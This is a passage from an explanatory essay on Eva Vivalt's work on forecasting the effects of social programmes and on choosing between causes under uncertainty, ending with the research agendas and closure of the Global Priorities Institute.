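Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the three groups, but their starting beliefs did differ. In her talk, Vivalt had described researchers as very sure that programmes would not work. In the 2023 paper, researchers expected smaller effects than policymakers did but were less certain, even though policymakers knew less about the research. The policymakers' optimism may have been reasonable, because their expectations were distributed much like the results of 36 studies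 of cash transfers, which had an average effect of 4.4 points within the range possible here. But each policymaker may have been too sure of their own estimate.

### The first hundred projects

When she gave the talk, Vivalt could only hope that forecasts of real social programmes would be accurate enough to use. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which she summarised on Bluesky in November 2025, is the first large test of their accuracy. It covers the 100 projects that research teams put on the platform between 2020 and 2024. More than 4,700 people made a total of 53,298 forecasts about them. Results were available for 66 of the projects, which accounted for about 34,000 of the forecasts.

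Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still "quite predictive" of the actual effect. This supports the talk's central claim that priors contain information. Because forecasts were too high on average, Vivalt advises funders, policymakers and researchers to collect them and then cut the predicted effects by about half.

After halving, only one of the ten forecasts in the mentoring example is still above 4 points (the 9, which becomes 4.5). The value of the trial therefore falls from 0.9 points to 0.05, or from 180 children to 10, and the ministry should no longer pay for it.

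It matters as much for choosing the size of a trial. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, the average forecast in the platform's pilot, a simple trial needs roughly 600 people in each group. If the true effect is half that, it needs about 2,450. A team that based its sample size on the raw forecasts would then probably fail to detect the effect and might wrongly conclude that the programme had failed.

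If forecasters habitually overestimate effects, almost any null result will look surprising next to their average forecast. Researchers who want to show that a null result is surprising should compare it with a forecast that has been lowered to correct for this bias.

The platform helped find good forecasters. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters" who did especially well. The paid panel was more accurate than other users. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the study's own field didn't help, much as in the typing task.

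Forecasters who said they were more confident were less accurate, whereas in the typing task the more confident students and online workers had done better. Vivalt (2025) followed the same people across studies and traced the result to a set of overconfident forecasters. A person's confident forecasts were slightly more accurate than their hesitant ones, but the people who were generally most confident tended to be less accurate. A ministry choosing advisers should therefore look at their past accuracy and ignore how sure they sound.

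### When everyone makes the same mistake

An audience member at the talk asked about cases where people's intuition is the opposite of what happens, as in some findings from social psychology. Asking more people then only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Vivalt acknowledged this risk, but her hunch was that people are right more often than not. If they weren't, decision-makers could learn this from the platform and stop using their priors. She had also suggested that statistical adjustments might remove some of the bias, including "extremizing", which makes forecasts more extreme. The record since then instead supports making predicted effects smaller.

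Her reply works well for the bias that the platform has found. If people overestimate by a factor of about two, dividing by two fixes most of the problem. But halving forecasts doesn't correct a wrong sign or change how the programmes rank, so a policymaker choosing between transfers and meals of equal cost would make the same choice before and after the correction. For that choice, the policymaker would do better to give more weight to forecasters with good records, which DellaVigna and Vivalt also recommend.

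Some shared errors come from the survey itself. In the pilot, people whose slider ran from −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations predicted an average effect of 0.12, while those whose slider ran from −1 to 1 predicted 0.21. The team responded by using the same slider range whenever researchers want to compare forecasts across studies. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show which range gives the better forecasts.

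Accuracy can also be measured only against study results, which are missing where forecasts are most useful. Every correction for overestimation comes from studies that somebody chose to run, finish and post on the platform. Nobody knows whether people overestimate by the same factor when they guess about programmes that no one has tried to evaluate.

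## How should uncertainty about effects shape the choice between causes?

When Vivalt set out her plans for GPI in 2023, she extended the lesson of her aid research to other causes. Global development is very well studied, and its results are still hard to predict. Vivalt reasoned that it would seem even harder to know what to do in areas with less evidence, but added that "decisions still have to be made."

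Vivalt had discussed the same problem in a 2020 conference talk, "Choosing effective causes in a radically uncertain world". According to her abstract, she described how uncertainty and lack of knowledge make it hard to choose the most cost-effective causes, and presented some possible ways forward.

### Does less evidence mean less predictable effects?

A field can have few studies and still be predictable if people understand how it works. Astronomers can work out where an asteroid will be in thirty years without randomized trials. Vivalt told Wiblin and Harris that she would expect medical results to generalize better than those of social programmes, because fewer things can go wrong between the treatment and the outcome.

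But most of the causes that compete with global health for effective altruists' money aren't like that. Someone who funds research on preventing nuclear war hopes that officials will read it and act on it, and that their rivals will respond sensibly. This takes more steps than raising a person's income with a small loan, and even small loans have unpredictable results. Vivalt's inference looks right for causes like this.

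Uncertainty about effects doesn't necessarily make the choice between causes harder, because the difficulty also depends on how far apart the options are. In a hypothetical example, three programmes have estimated values of 10, 12 and 1,000 units of good per dollar. Each estimate could be off by up to 100%, meaning that the true value is between half and twice the estimate. The first programme is then worth between 5 and 20, and the second between 6 and 24, so the error could easily reverse the choice between them. The third is worth at least 500, so it is the best choice even with this error.

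Errors in aid research can be worse than that, since an effect can turn out to be zero or negative. An example on GiveWell's blog uses an estimate whose error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation as large as the estimate. If the errors are like this and independent of each other, the programme estimated at 12 is worse than the one estimated at 10 about 45% of the time. The programme estimated at 1,000 is worse than the one estimated at 10 about 16% of the time. A donor who wants the highest expected value should still choose the programme estimated at 1,000, but could quite easily achieve nothing.

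All this takes the estimate of 1,000 at face value. GiveWell's approach combines an estimate with a prior, which can change it drastically. If programmes are typically worth 10, give or take 10, the weight on the large estimate is 10² / (10² + 1,000²), or about 0.0001, and the donor should expect a value of about 10.1. The estimate of 12 has a smaller error and so gets more weight. The donor should expect 10.8 from that programme, which now ranks above the one estimated at 1,000.

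With a different prior, the estimate shrinks much less. Suppose programmes commonly differ from the typical one by a factor of ten, and the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two. The same calculation, done on logarithms, then lowers 1,000 only to about 680. Even if the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, the best guess is still 100. So a donor needs to know how widely the options really differ before deciding how much to worry about errors.

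### Hanson and the bell curve

At EA Global in 2015, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that the effectiveness of different options follows a power law, in which a few are vastly better than the rest. The economist Robin Hanson (2015), in *Youth Movements*, pointed out that MacAskill presented no data, while Vivalt, in a talk at the same conference, had shown estimated effects that were close to a bell curve. If the best options are only slightly better than ordinary ones, a movement has much less reason to spend its time looking for them.

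Jeff Kaufman (2015), in *Effectiveness*, replied that Vivalt's chart showed effect sizes in standard deviations, such as the effect of better stoves on chest pain or of deworming on height, rather than cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness also depends on several other quantities, which multiply together. Suppose two programmes have the same effect size, 0.1 standard deviations, but one costs $2 per child and the other $100. The first is 50 times cheaper. If its outcome also matters five times as much to the child, it does 250 times as much good per dollar.

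Vivalt gave much the same answer when Wiblin raised Hanson's post in 2018. She told Wiblin and Harris that only about 10% of studies include any information on costs, and that those figures aren't very credible. Effect sizes also don't show how to value an extra year of school against an extra centimetre of height. The effects in AidGrade's database were fairly tightly clustered, and her model of a policymaker had compared programmes where one was worth 50% or 90% as much as the other. But she wasn't making any broader claim, "because there's just no data", and she agreed that cost-effectiveness could still vary widely.

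Kaufman plotted global health estimates from the Disease Control Priorities Project, which compares programmes by the years of healthy life they save per dollar. The estimates fitted an ordinary bell curve much less well than a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. By his figures, the median programme saves about 3.6 healthy years per $1,000, while one that is two standard deviations better, in roughly the top 2%, saves about 260.

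That is a 70-fold difference, but it exaggerates what a careful donor gains. Wiblin pointed out that if only one programme in ten works, picking at random still does a tenth as much good, on average, as picking the best. In Kaufman's data, a few excellent programmes raise the average to 21.5 healthy years saved per $1,000. A donor who finds a programme in the top 2% therefore does about twelve times better than one who picks at random, which is still enough to justify some research.

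Part of the spread may also come from errors in the estimates. Kaufman didn't think the estimates were very good, and Wiblin suspected that modelling mistakes made them look more varied than they are. A later analysis of the project's newer data, *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, found that a power law and a log-normal curve both fit, and that estimation error exaggerates how exceptional the best programmes are. Its author knew of no database covering a more comprehensive set of causes. Hanson was wrong about what Vivalt's data showed, but nobody has shown that whole causes differ by factors of a hundred.

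### Reforms too large for a trial

The development economist Lant Pritchett thinks the demand for rigorous evidence pushes donors towards small programmes. Wiblin read Vivalt a passage in which Pritchett contrasts reforms of whole economies or school systems, which can produce trillions in gains, with programmes that produce "at best mere millions" but let donors prove they caused the benefit. When a country's economy grows quickly, many people have contributed and none of them can show how much was due to them, so donors who want credit will avoid that kind of work.

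Vivalt had some sympathy for focusing on smaller questions, because it is so hard to know what is going on with large ones. She accepted that the field might be missing something by neglecting the large questions, but said she didn't know. She was less worried than Pritchett that officials care too much about impact evaluations, since in her experience few care about them at all, and a finance minister may instead take the advice of a best friend from high school.

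Her answer is reasonable, because the argument depends on how much advocacy raises a reform's chance of happening, and nobody knows that. Suppose a reform would be worth $1 trillion, and $1 million of advocacy raises its chance of happening by one in ten thousand. The expected gain is $100 million, far more than a well-tested programme is likely to achieve for the same money. If the advocacy raises the chance by only one in a million, the expected gain is $1 million and the donor roughly breaks even. The donor can't use a trial to distinguish these two cases, and probably can't rely on an adviser's intuition either.

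### Waiting to find out

One response to this kind of ignorance is to decide later. Vivalt told Hear This Idea in 2021 that waiting has option value if there is some hope of learning more, and that people should postpone some of their decisions. She said they are still in the "explore" part of the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. She connected this with patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give more later. The hosts added in their write-up that waiting makes particular sense when a mistake would have terrible consequences.

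Waiting, like running a trial, is valuable because it can reveal which programme is better, but delay also reduces the benefit. Suppose a foundation can choose a programme worth 10 for certain or one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30. If it chooses today, it should take the uncertain programme, which is worth 15 on average. If a year of research would reveal that programme's value, the foundation could then pick the better of the two and gain 20 on average, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than a quarter of the benefit.

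The case for waiting is strongest where evidence arrives quickly and the problem changes little in the meantime. It is much weaker for a pandemic that may come next year. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) also includes the difficulty that delaying an irreversible decision leaves it to people who may have different values. They might know more and still choose something the original donor would have hated.

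### Would perfect trials solve the problem?

In October 2020 Hilary Greaves, then GPI's director, gave a talk to students about what she calls cluelessness, uncertainty that would remain even if every aid trial generalized perfectly. Most of an action's effects lie in the distant future, where no trial can measure them. Greaves argued that these unmeasured effects probably outweigh the measured ones, even in expectation, and that we often can't tell whether they are good or bad.

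Greaves's example is a bed net that saves a child's life, adding perhaps 60 years of life. Saving the child also changes the size of later generations. The child may grow up and have children, or lower child mortality may lead families to have fewer. Even if Greaves knew whether the population would end up larger or smaller, she wouldn't know whether a larger one would be better, since it could affect economic growth, war and the risk of extinction. GiveWell has made its analysis of bed nets much more detailed, adding stillbirths and insecticide resistance to a model that in 2012 basically counted the deaths of young children. Greaves applauds this, but the analysis still leaves out the effects on later generations.

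The other responses she considered were to give up on effective altruism, make bold guesses about the far future, or ignore whatever people can't estimate. She tentatively preferred projects that aim directly at the far future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, because she thinks we have at least some idea whether we are helping with those.

Vivalt's inference gives a reason to doubt this last step. Projects aimed at the far future are among those with the least evidence, and hardly anyone alive today will be around to check the results. A commenter on the talk made a similar objection, comparing many such projects with PlayPumps, the children's roundabouts that were supposed to pump water in African villages. PlayPumps turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced, but people were able to find that out. Greaves could answer that bed nets have far-future effects too,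 so choosing them doesn't avoid the problem. The disagreement is about whether people can be confident that a project helps if they will never see its results.

Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, is worried about the values that go into the comparison. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), he argues that choosing between malaria and pandemic prevention requires a view on ethics, on how to treat small probabilities and on the worth of future people. Philosophers disagree about all of these, and usually the best argument against a view is that some of its implications seem wrong. Davis considers this much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Since effective altruists are already sceptical of single trials, he thinks they should be more sceptical of their rankings of causes.

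A person who is unsure which ethical theory is right also needs a method for combining the theories, and different methods give different results. Davis used a tool built at Rethink Priorities to change the method while keeping the same beliefs. Depending on the method, at least 75% of the money could go to any one of three causes: global health, animal welfare or preventing global catastrophes.

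Adding one project to a list of nine also changed the results a lot under the Borda method, which gives projects points for their place in each theory's ranking. In an invented example, someone gives 60% weight to a theory that ranks bed nets above hen welfare and 40% to one that ranks them the other way round, so bed nets win. A third project, on less painful pest control, then joins the list. The first theory ranks it last, and the second ranks it between hen welfare and bed nets. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, bed nets score 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and hen welfare now wins with 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4.

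More aid studies would reduce the uncertainty Vivalt measured, but they would do little to resolve disagreement between moral theories. A large gap between two options doesn't help either if the theories disagree about whether the gap exists. A project that scores 1,000 because it spares a great many hens scores nothing on a theory that gives hens no weight. Davis takes his argument as some support for spreading money across causes, but he still thinks some charities are plainly better than others.

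### What Vivalt planned for GPI

Vivalt wanted decisions under uncertainty to remain one of GPI's main subjects. The institute's economists had mostly worked on theory, and she planned to add empirical research on topics such as forecasting and how to get people to use evidence. She also wanted a loose network of economists at other universities, more mentoring for students and young researchers, and an expansion into psychology. She was cautious about AI, writing only that GPI was looking into whether it could contribute usefully, because AI could be "highly consequential in the near future".

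The Global Priorities Institute (2024) released separate research agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology on 29 November, replacing one that had combined philosophy and economics. The economics agenda asks how widely cost-effectiveness varies within and between causes, a question that Hanson's post had raised and nobody could answer. The answer would serve as a prior for adjusting rough estimates of programmes that nobody has evaluated thoroughly. The agenda also asks how far the results of impact evaluations generalize, and it cites Vivalt's work on both questions.

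The part on forecasting starts from the lack of solid evidence about unprecedented risks. Forecasts might help, but it is hard to reward someone for accuracy about an event that may happen after everyone involved has died. It is also unclear whether people who forecast the next year well can also forecast the next century well. The Global Priorities Institute noted that in some models short-term forecasts matter more than long-term ones, because people can adapt as they go.

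The same agenda has two parts on AI. One covers whether a few tasks that AI can't do would be enough to prevent explosive economic growth, and how governments should regulate a technology when they learn about it partly by letting people use it. The other covers how to design incentives so that AI systems tell the truth. These are the institute's questions, and Vivalt took no position on them in her own plans.

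By late 2024, most of the economics and psychology research that GPI supported took place at other universities. Vivalt thought this was how an academic field should grow, since professors are spread across many institutions and junior researchers eventually leave to join them. GPI had also skipped a year of its fellowship for doctoral students. She explained that the programme took a huge amount of researchers' time and that much of its benefit came from the few best participants.

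### How much is local advice worth?

In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Vivalt, Coville and KC studied how officials weigh different kinds of evidence. They surveyed 172 policymakers and aid-agency staff, mostly at development-bank workshops in cities including Marrakesh and Bangkok. Participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment, each with a study that had found a gain of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. The studies also varied in location, method and precision, and some programmes had a local expert's recommendation.

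Each extra point of estimated gain raised the odds that a policymaker would choose a programme by about 5%, while a local expert's recommendation raised them by about 30%, the same effect as 5.4 extra points. Having a study from the policymaker's own country rather than another region was worth 6.4 points. The median gain in AidGrade's 36 studies of cash transfers was 5.1 points, so policymakers would apparently give up more than the whole effect of a typical cash transfer programme to have either a local expert's recommendation or a local study.

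These figures are rough. The first has a standard error of 3 points, so the true value could be close to zero or above 10, and the choices were hypothetical. But if the preference for local studies is close to that strong, it is probably a mistake, because Vivalt had found no significant relationship between results from the same country. A policymaker could turn down a programme that gained 10 points abroad for one that gained 5 at home, and get little extra certainty. The value of the expert's advice depends on the expert's record, which policymakers rarely have access to.

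The Global Priorities Institute also lists a 2024 paper, *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, by Bell and Mattie Toma, one of the economists Vivalt had hoped to work with at GPI. Vivalt and colleagues describe an earlier version of the research as a study of how decision aids affect policy choices. Such aids could be useful if officials neglect the size of a programme's effect, but neither paper is close to helping anyone choose between causes such as malaria and nuclear war.

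### The end of the institute

Vivalt directed GPI for less than two years. She announced the move in April 2023. Soon after the new agendas appeared, she said she had resigned for personal reasons and that the philosopher Adam Bales would be acting director. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

GPI did not give a reason for its closure in its published history. Vivalt had acknowledged in late 2024 that funding was less readily available than before, but she also warned readers against drawing conclusions from one funder's public list of grants. Any claim that GPI closed because it ran out of money is therefore a guess. GPI's research agendas are still online.
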